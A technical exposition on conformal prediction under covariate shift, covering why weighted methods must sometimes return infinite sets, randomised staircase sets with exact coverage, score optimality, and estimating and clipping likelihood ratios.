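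This lower bound is positive exactly when p_test(x) > α. So at every input where weighted split conformal prediction returns the whole line, any other method with the same validity must also sometimes return an infinite set.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if every label has a probability of at least c of being in the set, the set has infinite length with probability at least c. A set of length at most a leaves out at least b of any window of length a + b, but on average the set leaves out at most a share 1 − c of the window. The probability that its length is at most a is therefore no more than (1 − c)(a + b)/b, which falls to 1 − c as b grows. The result follows because this holds for every finite a.

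For designs from the rare family, c averages 0.86, so at least 21.5% of all sets must be infinite. The remaining difference from 25% comes from not using randomness. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes a randomised set that includes the labels beyond the largest calibration error only with a computed probability.

Li also gives a small example in which a method gives shorter intervals on average because it is valid only for independent examples. There is one calibration example, labels lie between 0 and 1, and the target coverage is 75%. The method returns the interval from 0 to 0.25 if the calibration label is at most 0.25, and the whole range otherwise. If the labels are independent and each is at most 0.25 with probability θ, the coverage is 1 − θ + θ², which is never below 75%. But if the calibration and test labels are dependent,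 so that exactly one of them is always at most 0.25, the coverage is only 50%. In Li's example, θ is 1/2 and the method's intervals have an average length of 0.625, compared with 0.6875 for the best method valid for all exchangeable data.

Li also shows that when w has no upper limit over the test inputs, every method with the wider validity produces sets of infinite average length, however large the calibration sample. This applies to the normal example for any shift above zero. At δ = 1, only about one set in 80,000 is infinite, but that is enough to make the average length infinite.

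All these results assume that w is known. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that if neither w nor the distribution of the label given the input is known, no set of finite length can have guaranteed coverage at a finite sample size.

### Coverage at every single input

Infinite sets become unavoidable almost everywhere if the user asks for per-input coverage, which is coverage of at least 1 − α at each x separately. To see why, suppose all the test inputs come from a small ball around x and are distributed within it in the same way as the calibration inputs there. Weighting then gives every calibration example in the ball the same weight as the test input, and all the others weight 0. At α = 0.1, the set is finite only if the ball contains at least nine calibration examples. As the ball shrinks towards x, it eventually contains none, and the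 set is the whole line.

This limit also applies to methods that don't use weighting. Vovk proved in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that a method that guarantees coverage at each input for every distribution must return sets of infinite average length. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* restates the result: for any distribution of the data, the average length is infinite at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. With continuous inputs, every x has zero probability, so the average length is infinite at almost every x.

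Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof of a slightly stronger version. They fix any input x and any label y, and change the distribution of the data so that an example is exactly (x, y) with a small probability η and otherwise comes from the original distribution. Under the changed distribution, an input equal to x always has the label y, so per-input coverage requires the set at x to include y with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n examples contains the added example with probability at most nη. This probability goes to zero as η does, so the set must also include y with probability at least 1 − α under the original distribution. This holds for every y, so by the earlier window argument, the set's length is infinite with probability at least 1 − α.

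In their 2026 paper on hypothesis testing, Tibshirani and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating each excluded label as rejected by a statistical test. They replace the label distribution at a single input with a uniform distribution over the whole range of labels. Because a continuous distribution almost never produces exactly that input, the labelled data look the same as before, and no test can detect the change. The set must therefore contain a uniformly drawn label with probability at least 1 − α. For labels between 0 and 10 and α = 0.1, the set's average length must be at least 9. If labels are unbounded, the same argument applies to longer and longer ranges, so the average length is infinite.

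A trivial method that ignores the data, returning the whole line with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise, does as well as this limit allows. The theorem applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, even simple and smooth ones. The data cannot rule out a sudden jump at an unseen input, so a distribution-free method must allow for one at every such input.

Requiring coverage only within large groups helps only a little. Suppose a doctor wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, without naming the groups in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* proves that no method can produce much shorter sets on average. At 99.5%, a finite set requires at least 199 calibration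 examples.

### What marginal coverage does not require

Per-input coverage would guarantee coverage under every possible covariate shift, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. Weighted conformal prediction is designed to provide coverage under only one known shift, a weaker requirement that finite sets can often satisfy. The theorem about single inputs therefore does not show that a method with marginal coverage must return an infinite set at every distant input.

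A method can have valid marginal coverage even if it misses every label in some region. Suppose the rare protein family makes up 5% of the new designs instead of 25%, with everything else unchanged. Weighted split conformal prediction still returns the whole line for almost all of that 5%. Another method could return the empty set for the family and run ordinary conformal prediction on all other designs with a miscoverage level of 0.05/0.95. Its total miss rate would be at most 5% + 95% × (0.05/0.95) = 10%, and none of its sets would be infinite. This doesn't contradict the lower bound q(1 − ε)^n − α, which is negative here.

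In the normal example, the bound requires infinite sets only when the shift is large. At δ = 3, using all inputs above 3.4 as the region gives a bound of 14.6%. At δ = 2, no region makes q(1 − ε)^n larger than about 6%, so the bound is again negative. Weighted split conformal prediction still returns the whole line for 9% of test inputs.

An engineer who cares about the rare family is better off with infinite sets than with empty ones, though, because an infinite set shows that the calibration data cannot support a bounded range at the chosen confidence.

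### Assumptions that would remove the infinite sets

The proofs assume that labels in an unseen region could be anything. A user who can justify an assumption about those labels can get finite sets.

**Bounded labels.** If a detector can only record brightness between 0 and 10, the largest possible set is that range, which is finite but provides no information about the protein. Rescaling an unbounded label to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't help either, because a set that covers the whole interval becomes the whole line when the user converts it back to the original units.

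A smoothness assumption can make a finite set possible without any weights. Suppose a single mutation can change a protein's brightness by at most 0.3. Then a design four mutations away from a measured protein has a brightness within 1.2 of that protein's, apart from measurement noise. The figure of 0.3 has to come from outside the data, because it can't be checked where there are no labelled examples, and it would be wrong if a single mutation switched off the fluorescence. Weaker smoothness assumptions, which give no such figure, generally lead to per-input coverage only as the sample size approaches infinity.

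**A parametric model.** If the label is a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise of constant size, the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every single input, as the 2026 paper on hypothesis testing recalls. Its half-length is proportional to

√(1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x),

where X is the table of inputs in the labelled data. With one input, no intercept and 1,000 standard normal examples, the 90% interval is about ±1.65 noise standard deviations at x = 0 and ±1.68 at x = 6. Weighted conformal prediction with the same number of examples and a shift of δ = 3 returns the whole line at x = 6. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the line stays straight. If it bends beyond x = 3, the textbook interval can miss every label there, and data from below 3 would give no warning.

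Computing the weights without inputs that do not affect the label also prevents some infinite sets. In Pournaderi's simulation, compressing the inputs to a single number before computing the weights reduced the share of infinite sets from 37.8% to 8.0%, with average coverage of 92.3% for a 90% target. If the compression loses information relevant to the label, the shift can change the distribution of the label given the compressed input, and the guaranteed coverage falls by up to the average size of that change.

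## Randomised staircase sets and exact coverage

The infinite sets can raise average coverage above the requested level. In the hospital where infants are rare in calibration but make up half of the later patients, practically every infant gets the whole real line, which always contains the true value. When the 100 calibration scans include no infants, the sets for adults have coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%. Overall coverage is then about 95%, although the hospital asked for 90%.

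If infants were 99% of the later patients, coverage would be about 99.9%, so no upper bound below 100% can hold for every shift. Fannjiang and colleagues solve this by randomising part of the construction, which gives exact coverage, meaning marginal coverage equal to 1 − α instead of at least 1 − α.

### A threshold with a random component

The excess comes from jumps in the running total of shares, such as the one at error 9 in the worked example with nine calibration proteins and α = 0.2. Suppose the test protein's error is above 9, so the example's table shows all ten errors in their true order. Given this bag of ten proteins, a threshold of 8 covers the test label with probability 0.525, and a threshold of 9 covers it with probability 0.925.

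A random choice between the two thresholds can give the intended 0.8. If the threshold is 9 with probability 0.6875 and 8 otherwise, coverage is 0.525 + 0.6875 × 0.4 = 0.8. In general, let Q be the ordinary threshold, L the next smaller error, and F(Q) and F(L) the running totals at each. The randomised quantile equals Q with probability

(1 − α − F(L)) / (F(Q) − F(L))

and equals L otherwise.

The user doesn't know where the test error falls among the calibration errors, so they have to check each candidate label. They place the test share, p_test, at the candidate's error, find the randomised quantile, and keep the candidate if its error is no larger than that quantile. Let A_i be the total share of the i smallest calibration errors, with A_0 = 0. If a candidate's error lies between the i-th and (i+1)-th smallest calibration errors, the shares below it add up to A_i, and including its own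 share brings the total to A_i + p_test.

If A_i + p_test is at most 1 − α, the candidate always stays in the set. If A_i is already 1 − α or more, the candidate is always out. In between, the candidate's own score is Q, and the candidate stays in only when the random choice falls on Q. Here F(L) is A_i and F(Q) − F(L) is p_test, so a single formula gives the probability of including the label in all three cases:

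(1 − α − A_i) / p_test, cut to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it is above 1.

Li gives this closed form in a version that also handles tied scores.

The formula depends on the label only through i, so all labels between two neighbouring calibration errors have the same probability. With absolute errors, such a band consists of two intervals, one on each side of the prediction. The probability falls in steps as the bands get further from the prediction, and Fannjiang and colleagues call the result the randomised staircase confidence set. To build it:

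1. Sort the m calibration errors and compute the calibration shares and the test share, as in the ordinary weighted method.
2. For each i from 0 to m, compute A_i and the probability above.
3. Include the band between the i-th error and the next with that probability. The last band, i = m, runs from the largest calibration error out to infinity on both sides.

After the sort, the number of operations is proportional to m. Fannjiang and colleagues first define a set in which each label has its own random threshold. A user could only approximate this set on a grid of labels. Grouping the labels into bands removes the need for a grid. With scaled scores, the band edges lie at the prediction plus or minus each calibration score times u(x), and the rest is unchanged.

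### A worked example

Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 3.2 for a new protein. The four calibration errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with likelihood ratios of 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The new protein has a ratio of 1. The five ratios add up to 4, so dividing each by 4 gives calibration shares of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and a test share of 0.25.

| Distance from the prediction | A_i | Probability at α = 0.3 | Probability at α = 0.1 |
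|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Beyond 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 |

At α = 0.3, for instance, the third band has probability (0.7 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.8. The ordinary weighted set is 3.2 ± 0.8, which has length 1.6. Each bounded band has total length 0.4, so the staircase set has average length 0.4 × (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 1.2.

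At α = 0.1, the ordinary set is the whole real line because the test share exceeds α. The staircase set is the whole line with probability 0.6 and the interval 3.2 ± 0.8 otherwise.

The ordinary weighted set contains every band whose probability is above 0, so the staircase set always lies inside it.

A program that stores F(L) and F(Q) separately has to update both at every calibration error. In the example at α = 0.3, if F(L) were still 0.50 when the calculation reached the fourth band, that band's probability would be (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5 instead of 0.2, and coverage would be too high. The closed form avoids this mistake because it needs only A_i and p_test.

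### Why the coverage is exact

The proof uses the same bag of m + 1 examples as the one for the ordinary weighted method. We order the examples by true error, leaving ties aside, and call their shares p_1, …, p_{m+1}. The shares don't depend on which example is the test example, because the denominator is always the total likelihood ratio of the bag. We define B_k = p_1 + … + p_k, with B_0 = 0.

Given the bag, the k-th example is the test example with probability p_k. When it is, the calibration examples with smaller errors have a total share of B_{k−1}, so the set includes the true label with probability (1 − α − B_{k−1})/p_k, cut to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the k-th example's contribution to coverage,

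min(B_k, 1 − α) − min(B_{k−1}, 1 − α).

This is the part of the k-th share that lies below 1 − α in the running total. When the contributions are added up, each term cancels against the next, and what remains is

min(1, 1 − α) − min(0, 1 − α) = 1 − α.

The result holds for every bag, so it holds on average over bags.

In the four-error example at α = 0.3, suppose the new protein's true error is 0.5. The shares in order are 0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The first two shares count in full, the third counts for 0.20 of its 0.25, and the last two count for nothing, for a total of 0.70. The ordinary method would count all of the third share and reach 0.75.

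The argument uses only the shares, so it applies to all weighted exchangeable data, including dependent examples, as Li proves. Coverage is still an average over calibration samples and test inputs, and now also over the random draws.

The rule needs a small change when errors are tied, because Fannjiang and colleagues assume that all scores differ. In Li's version, A_i counts only errors strictly smaller than the candidate's, and the denominator is p_test plus the shares of all calibration examples tied with the candidate. Even if every error were the same size, Li's rule would include labels at exactly that distance with probability 1 − α, so coverage would still be exact.

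Without a shift, randomisation changes little. With 20 calibration errors and α = 0.1, the randomised threshold is the 19th smallest error with probability 0.9 and the 18th otherwise, which lowers coverage from 90.5% to 90%. With 19 errors, randomisation changes nothing because coverage is already 18/20, or 90%, without it.

### How often the set is infinite or empty

For the outermost band, A_m is 1 − p_test, and the formula becomes

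1 − α/p_test

when p_test is above α, and 0 otherwise. This is the probability of an infinite set. The inputs at which an infinite set is possible are the same as for the ordinary weighted method, but there the set is infinite every time. With only eight calibration examples, no shift and α = 0.1, the test share is 1/9, so the staircase set is infinite 10% of the time and otherwise extends as far as the largest calibration error.

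In the nine-protein example, the protein with a likelihood ratio of 3 has a test share of 0.245, so its staircase set is infinite with probability 0.18 at α = 0.2. In the hospital where infants are rare, an infant's test share is 0.91, and the set is infinite with probability 0.89 at α = 0.1. As inputs get more distant, the test share p_test approaches 1 and the probability of an infinite set approaches 1 − α.

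To see the effect over a whole test population, take the normal example again, with 1,000 calibration examples, α = 0.1 and the approximation W ≈ 1,000. Infinite sets are possible when w(x) is above 111. Since α/p_test equals α + αW/w(x), the average probability of an infinite set is

0.9 × P_test(w > 111) − 100 × P_cal(w > 111),

because averaging 1/w(x) over the test distribution turns test probabilities back into calibration probabilities. At δ = 2 this is 0.9 × 0.0877 − 100 × 0.000396, or about 4%, compared with 9% for the ordinary weighted method. At δ = 3 it is about 32%, compared with 47%.

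No method with the same validity can return infinite sets less often, because 1 − α/p_test equals Li's lower bound, (1 − α) − αW/w(x). In the rare protein family example, the staircase set is infinite for 21.5% of the designs, the minimum possible under this bound.

A randomised staircase set can also be empty when p_test exceeds 1 − α. The innermost band is included with probability (1 − α)/p_test, which is then below 1, so no label is certain to be in the set, not even the prediction itself. For an infant with a test share of 0.91, the innermost band is missing about 1% of the time. An empty set is one of the misses that α allows, and it falls on this input by chance. It doesn't mean that the network has detected a contradiction or that no brightness or diagnosis is possible.

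### One random draw or one for each band

The coverage proof uses only the probability that the set includes each label, so it holds whether the bands are included independently or together. Fannjiang and colleagues make an independent draw for each band, whereas Li uses one draw for the whole set.

In Li's version, the user draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it for every candidate label. The label stays in the set if

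(total share of the calibration errors larger than the candidate's) + U × p_test > α.

In the four-error example at α = 0.3, two calibration errors are larger than a candidate error of 0.5, and their total share is 0.25. The candidate stays in the set if 0.25 + 0.25U is above 0.3, which means U must be above 0.2. This happens with probability 0.8, as in the table. Without a shift, the rule counts the calibration errors larger than the candidate's, adds U instead of 1, and divides by m + 1. The rule applies an older idea from statistics. In their 2026 paper on hypothesis testing, Tibshirani and colleagues note that auxiliary randomisation makes the permutation test behind conformal prediction exact.

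A smaller candidate error makes the left-hand side larger, so if a label passes, every label closer to the prediction also passes. With absolute errors, the set is therefore either empty or an interval around the prediction. In the example, the interval is ±0.8 with probability 0.2, ±0.6 with probability 0.6, and ±0.4 with probability 0.2.

With independent draws, the set can include the fourth band but exclude the third. This happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the set then consists of 3.2 ± 0.4 and two detached pieces between 0.6 and 0.8 from the prediction. The average length is 1.2 whether or not the draws are independent.

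The difference between shared and independent draws is greater at distant inputs. Suppose p_test is almost 1, α is 0.1 and there are 100 calibration errors, so that each of the 101 bands is included with a probability of about 0.9. One shared draw gives the whole line about 90% of the time and the empty set about 10% of the time, as does the trivial method that ignores the data. Independent draws nearly always give a set with about ten bands missing at random. These gaps carry no information about the label, but a reader could easily mistake them for a finding. A single shared draw gives sets that are easier to interpret, with the same coverage and average length.

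### The shortest sets on average

Exact coverage removes one source of unnecessary length. The choice of score is another, and Li's main theorem identifies the best one. Let f(y | x) be the density of the label given the input. For every calibration sample size, the randomised weighted rule with the score

1 / f(y | x)

has the shortest expected length, averaged over calibration data and test inputs, among all rules with coverage of at least 1 − α for every weighted exchangeable distribution with the given likelihood ratio. The rules in this comparison may use randomness or not, and may return sets of any shape. If the density has two separate peaks, the best set can consist of two pieces.

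The proof treats coverage as something to buy at the lowest price.

1. The length of a set equals the average of 1/f(y | x) over labels drawn from f, counting only labels in the set. Each covered label therefore costs 1/f, so labels with high density are cheap.
2. Given the bag, the expected length is the sum, over its m + 1 examples, of the example's share times its cost times the probability that the rule covers it as the test example.
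3. As in the proof of Li's lower bound, a valid rule must cover a total share of at least 1 − α in every bag separately, because each bag on its own defines a weighted exchangeable distribution.
4. The cheapest way to reach this total is to cover the examples in order of cost and to cover the last one only with the probability that brings the total to exactly 1 − α. The randomised rule with the score 1/f does this in every bag.

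For example, suppose a bag has three examples with shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, covering them requires lengths of 2, 4 and 10, and α is 0.25. Always covering the first two and covering the third half the time gives coverage of 0.75 and an expected length of 0.5 + 1 + 2.5 = 4. Always covering the last two and never the first gives the same coverage, but an expected length of 6.

Step 3 fails for rules that are valid only for independent examples. Such rules can cover less than 1 − α in some bags and compensate with higher coverage in others. The method in Li's example with one calibration label got its shorter intervals this way.

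Tibshirani and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for exchangeable data two months earlier, using the Neyman–Pearson theory of optimal tests. Li also cites earlier work by Hoff (2023) and by Koning and van Meer (2025). The likelihood ratio determines the weights in the new version, but the best score is 1/f with or without a shift.

Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so absolute error is optimal if the network correctly predicts the centre of the label's distribution and the noise around that centre is symmetric, most likely near the centre, and the same at every input. When the noise varies between inputs, the sets with the shortest average length don't cover all inputs equally well. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 at half of the test inputs and 3 at the other half, and the calibration sample is very large. A correctly scaled score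 gives 90% coverage in both halves and an average length of 6.58. The optimal score reduces the average length to 6.27, but coverage is about 96% for the less noisy inputs and 84% for the noisier ones, where each extra percentage point of coverage adds more length. An engineer who cares most about hard-to-predict proteins might prefer the correctly scaled score, even though its sets are longer on average.

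In practice f is unknown, so a network or another model has to estimate it. If the estimate comes from data separate from the calibration data, coverage remains exact, but the sets may no longer be the shortest. Li bounds the extra expected length by the average difference between the estimated and true values of 1/f. If labels lie in a limited range and the true density is never below c, a simpler bound on the extra length is e/c, where e is the average area between the estimated and true density curves. For labels between 0 and 10, with e = 0.1 and c = 0.05, this bound is 2 units. In most of Li's experiments with strong shifts, sets based on an estimated density were shorter on average than those of a competing weighted method designed for short intervals, although the two methods did not always achieve equal coverage.

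With unbounded labels, the minimum in the theorem may be infinite even when the likelihood ratio has an upper limit. In the hospital with likelihood ratios of 0.1 for infants and 1.9 for adults, suppose the 100 calibration patients are drawn at random from a population with equal numbers of each. At α = 0.1, an adult can get an infinite set only if at most three of the 100 are adults. This has a probability of only about 10⁻²⁵, but that is enough to make the average length infinite for every valid rule, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a good score from a bad one. It can be used when the label has a natural range, such as a detector's limits, because the average length is then finite.

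### Whether to let chance decide

Two analysts with the same network, calibration data and test protein can get different staircase sets, because each set depends on a random draw. In the four-error example at α = 0.1, one may report that the brightness lies between 2.4 and 4.0 and the other that it could be anything. The bounded set is not evidence that the network is more accurate, and it misses the true brightness if the network's error is above 0.8.

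The draw can also be misused. An analyst who repeats the calculation up to five times and stops at the first bounded set will get one with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, but the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Fixing the random seed before looking at any results prevents this. Another solution is to publish the probabilities themselves, because the staircase in the table is the same for every analyst.

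Randomisation often makes coverage only slightly more exact. If no example's share of the total weight is above 1%, the ordinary weighted method's coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than one percentage point, and there is little reason to accept random sets. The gain is large only when a few examples dominate the weights, and then the set depends more on the random draw.

For a single costly decision, such as whether to synthesise one protein, the ordinary set is the better choice. It always contains the staircase set, so it covers the true label whenever the staircase set does, and it depends only on the data. A guarantee about long-run averages may not suit such a decision. *Toward Trustworthy Scientific Inquiry and Design with Machine Learning* (Wong-Fannjiang, 2023), a dissertation by the lead author of the 2022 paper, leaves open whether this kind of guarantee serves design better than a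 Bayesian one, which expresses degrees of belief about the case at hand.

Staircase sets are more useful for evaluating a method over many designs, as Fannjiang and colleagues did for the protein shells of viruses. If ordinary weighted sets have 95% coverage when the nominal level is 90%, the cause may be a few large shares or wrong weights. In theory, staircase sets have 90% coverage when averaged over many calibration samples and test inputs, so a clear departure in either direction is evidence that the likelihood ratios are wrong or that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

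## Estimating the likelihood ratio for neural-network inputs

All the methods so far use the likelihood ratio w(x), which users rarely know outside simulations. How hard it is to obtain depends on what they know about the two input distributions.

The likelihood ratio is easiest to obtain when someone designed both the calibration and test distributions. If one computer program drew the calibration proteins and another drew the test proteins, the engineer can compute any sequence's probability under each program and divide the test probability by the calibration probability. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) applies the same idea to randomised trials. Suppose doctors want to predict how any patient would respond to a drug. The calibration data come from patients who received the drug, because only their responses to it were observed.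 If patients of type x received it with probability e(x), the likelihood ratio is proportional to 1/e(x). A trial that treats 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones therefore gives weights of 1.25 and 5, respectively. These weights follow from the trial's design and don't have to be estimated, so the coverage guarantee holds in full.

Sometimes the user knows only one of the two distributions. For example, a program that generates new protein sequences may report the probability of each, while the older measured proteins come from many unrelated laboratory projects. The user then has to estimate f_cal, and errors matter most where f_cal is small, because it is the denominator of w. It is somewhat easier when the user knows f_cal and has to estimate f_test. The true ratio averages 1 over the calibration distribution, so the user can discard any candidate ratio with a higher average. *Weight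 Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows that discarding these candidates reduces the amount of data needed to learn the ratio.

Usually the user knows neither distribution but has unlabelled test inputs, such as the sequences of new designs that have not yet been made. The user must then estimate the ratio by comparing inputs sampled from each distribution.

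### Training a classifier to tell the two sources apart

The usual method turns the comparison into a classification problem.

1. Collect inputs from the calibration source and from the test source, and mark each with its origin.
2. Train a classifier to output η(x), the probability that input x came from the test source.
3. Use the odds, η(x)/(1 − η(x)), as the estimate of w(x).

By Bayes' rule, the odds from an ideal classifier equal w(x) times the number of test inputs in step 1 divided by the number of calibration inputs. This ratio is the same for every x, so it cancels in the shares. If η is 0.75 for one sequence and 0.2 for another, the odds are 3 and 0.25, so the first sequence has 12 times the weight of the second.

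The inputs in step 1 should not include the m calibration examples. A flexible classifier can memorise its training inputs, and it would then give the calibration examples odds close to 0, making their total weight W too small and the test shares too large. For this reason, Lei and Candès fit the ratio on the training part of the data.

With the five inputs of the airfoil data, estimated ratios gave almost the same average coverage as the true ones.

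### How much coverage an inaccurate ratio can cost

Suppose the user has an estimate ŵ from separate data, scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution. This estimate is the exact likelihood ratio for an imaginary population whose inputs have density ŵ(x)f_cal(x), so the weighted sets have coverage of at least 1 − α in that population. The probability of any event differs between the imaginary population and the real one by at most half the total absolute difference between their input densities. This gives the bound that Lei and Candès prove:

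coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E_cal |ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where E_cal is the average over the calibration distribution.

In the hospital example, the true ratios are 0.1 for infants and 1.9 for adults, and half of the calibration population are infants. Suppose a classifier gives 0.4 and 1.6 instead. Both estimates are off by 0.3, so coverage could fall by up to 15 percentage points, from 90% to 75%. This maximum drop equals the error in the share of infants, which is 20% under the estimated weights but 5% in the real population.

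The actual loss of coverage is usually much smaller than the bound. If the weighted sets miss 1% of infants and 12.25% of adults, the miss rate is 10% for the estimated mix and 11.7% for the real patients, a loss of 1.7 points. Coverage would fall by the full 15 points only if the sets missed none of the infants, whose share the classifier overestimates, and all of the extra adults. The user can't compute the bound because it depends on the true likelihood ratio.

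### Why the estimates fail for images and sequences

Small shifts in many input features add up to a large one. If 100 independent, normally distributed features each move by 0.3 standard deviations, the combined shift is √100 × 0.3 = 3 standard deviations. With a shift of that size and 1,000 calibration examples, about 47% of test inputs get infinite confidence sets, as in the earlier normal-shift example, even if the user knows the likelihood ratio exactly.

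Details that are irrelevant to the label can make the shift even larger. If every calibration photograph has a date stamp and no test photograph does, a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly. The true likelihood ratio is then 0 for the calibration photographs and infinite for the test photographs.

A classifier can also separate calibration inputs from test inputs when there is no shift. With 500 calibration images and 500 test images from the same distribution, each described by 2,048 numbers, a linear boundary can almost always split the images into any two groups, because there are more numbers per image than images. Logistic regression without a penalty then increases its coefficients without limit. The estimated probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the estimated ratios approach 0 and infinity, although the true ratio is 1 everywhere. On new images from either source, the classifier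 gives extreme odds in both directions more or less at random, so a few calibration images have nearly all the weight.

The estimated ratio can also be inaccurate when there are few input variables. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* reports that weighted conformal prediction returned infinite sets more than 50% of the time on synthetic data with four input variables, and more than 90% of the time on a version of the airfoil data. The shift in the synthetic data was mild enough that, with the exact ratio and 300 calibration examples, fewer than 1% of the sets would be infinite, so errors in the estimated ratio probably caused most of the infinite sets there.

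### Using the network's learned features

A common fix is to train the classifier on the features from the prediction network's last hidden layer. The likelihood ratio of a feature vector is the average of w(x) over all calibration inputs with those features. This averaging makes the weights vary less, so infinite sets usually become rarer.

As with any compression of the inputs, the coverage guarantee now holds only if the distribution of the label given the features stays the same after the shift. It stays the same if the features keep everything relevant to the label. It also stays the same if the shift depends on the input only through the features, because inputs with the same features then have the same distribution before and after the shift.

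A network can easily violate both conditions. Suppose one position in the protein never varied in the labelled data, so the network's learned features don't depend on it, and the new designs have mutations there that switch off the fluorescence. The ratio computed from the full sequences is infinite for these designs, so each one's confidence set is the whole real line. But the designs have the same features as ordinary proteins, so the ratio computed from the features is close to 1, and the resulting sets are finite but miss the label.

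Learned features don't always prevent separation either. ResNet50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, the same number as in the example with 1,000 images.

### Clipping the ratios

Clipping replaces extreme ratios with a fixed limit. In the airfoil study, Tibshirani and colleagues clipped the random forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which keeps the odds between 1/99 and 99.

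Suppose a classifier perfectly separates 1,000 calibration inputs from the test inputs. Clipping its probabilities at 0.01 and 0.99 gives each calibration input a weight of 1/99, and these weights total W ≈ 10. A test input has a weight of 99, so its share of the total weight is 0.91. This exceeds α = 0.1, so its confidence set is still the whole line. Clipping at 0.1 and 0.9 instead gives calibration weights of 1/9, W ≈ 111, and a test weight of 9. The test share falls to 0.075, and the set becomes finite, extending as far as the 973rd smallest of the 1,000 calibration errors.

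The second calculation used no more information about the labels than the first. All the calibration weights are equal, so the set is an ordinary conformal set at a somewhat higher level, applied to inputs that look nothing like the calibration data. Reports of finite sets after clipping should also give the clipping limit and the number of sets that would be infinite without it.

When the two distributions do overlap, clipping has a measurable cost. Wang and Goel define the clipping bias for a limit B as

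Δ_B = E_cal[ max(w(X) − B, 0) ] = 1 − E_cal[ min(w(X), B) ].

Δ_B is the test probability that the clipped weights leave out, and coverage can fall by at most Δ_B if the clipped ratio is otherwise correct. If the ratio has the right scale, the user can estimate Δ_B as 1 minus the average clipped ratio over a fresh sample of calibration inputs. Wang and Goel then raise the target coverage level by this estimate plus a margin for estimation error.

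In the normal example with δ = 2 and 1,000 calibration examples, 9% of the sets are infinite at α = 0.1. Clipping the ratios at B = 50 makes W about 908. A set would then be infinite only if the test input's ratio exceeded 101, so none are. However, the clipping bias is 0.092, and correcting for it raises the target from 90% to 99.2%. At that target, sets are infinite for ratios above about 7.7, and roughly half of the test inputs get infinite sets, which is more than clipping removed. Wang and Goel's formula leaves out the test share, so its threshold stays finite until the raised target exceeds 100%, but at 99.2% the threshold depends on the very largest errors.

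Clipping works best when extreme ratios are possible but few test inputs have them. Wang and Goel give an example in which calibration inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and w(x) = 1/(2√x). The average of w(x)² is infinite, but clipping the ratio at B introduces a bias of only 1/(4B). Clipping at 10 reduces coverage by at most 2.5 percentage points, compared with up to 25 points for ordinary conformal prediction.

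Wang and Goel also change when the clipping happens. Most users estimate the ratio first and clip it afterwards, by which time a few extreme values may have distorted the whole estimate. Wang and Goel instead search only among functions that are already clipped, and choose the one that minimises

½ × (average of ŵ(x)² over calibration inputs) − (average of ŵ(x) over test inputs).

This is half the mean squared error of ŵ, up to a constant. The unknown w drops out because, for any function g, the average of w(x)g(x) over the calibration distribution equals the average of g(x) over the test distribution. The method's guarantee requires the clipped true ratio to be one of the candidate functions or close to one. Searching the candidates is generally a hard optimisation problem.

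One test of the method used photographs from wildlife cameras, each to be identified as one of 182 species. Each of 30 trials used calibration images from 20 locations and test images from 20 others, with the ratio fitted on a pretrained network's features. At a nominal coverage of 80%, ordinary conformal prediction had clearly lower coverage on average. The clipped method averaged close to 80% and varied least between trials, but with clipping limits of 40 and 80 its coverage was well below 80%. Clipping bias shrinks as the limit rises, so coverage probably fell because the looser limits let the estimated ratio overfit.

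### Penalties and moment matching

Penalizing the classifier's coefficients has a similar effect to clipping, because it pulls all the odds towards the same value. In the extreme case, the weights are equal and the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction. A strong penalty can therefore remove infinite sets along with the correction for the shift.

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the ratio separately. They learn the threshold itself as a function q(x) of the input, by minimising the sum of two terms. One is the pinball loss on the calibration errors, which charges 1 − α for each unit by which an error exceeds the threshold and α for each unit by which it falls short. Minimising this loss alone gives the (1 − α)-quantile of the errors. The other is a penalty,

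λ × [ average of (βq(x))² over calibration inputs − 2 × average of βq(x) over test inputs ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and β is a scale factor that the method also learns. By the same identity that Wang and Goel use, the expression in brackets is the mean squared difference between βq and w, up to a constant. The penalty therefore pulls the threshold towards a multiple of the true ratio, although nobody has computed that ratio.

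Suppose the threshold can be any linear combination of some fixed features. At the minimum of the pinball loss, no small change in the threshold can reduce the loss, so the weighted miss rate equals α for every weighting in the class of such combinations. If the class contains the likelihood ratio w, this includes the weighting that gives the test population. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, coverage stays at 1 − α or above when the penalty is included. If w lies outside the class, coverage can fall by up to the root-mean-square distance between w and the class.

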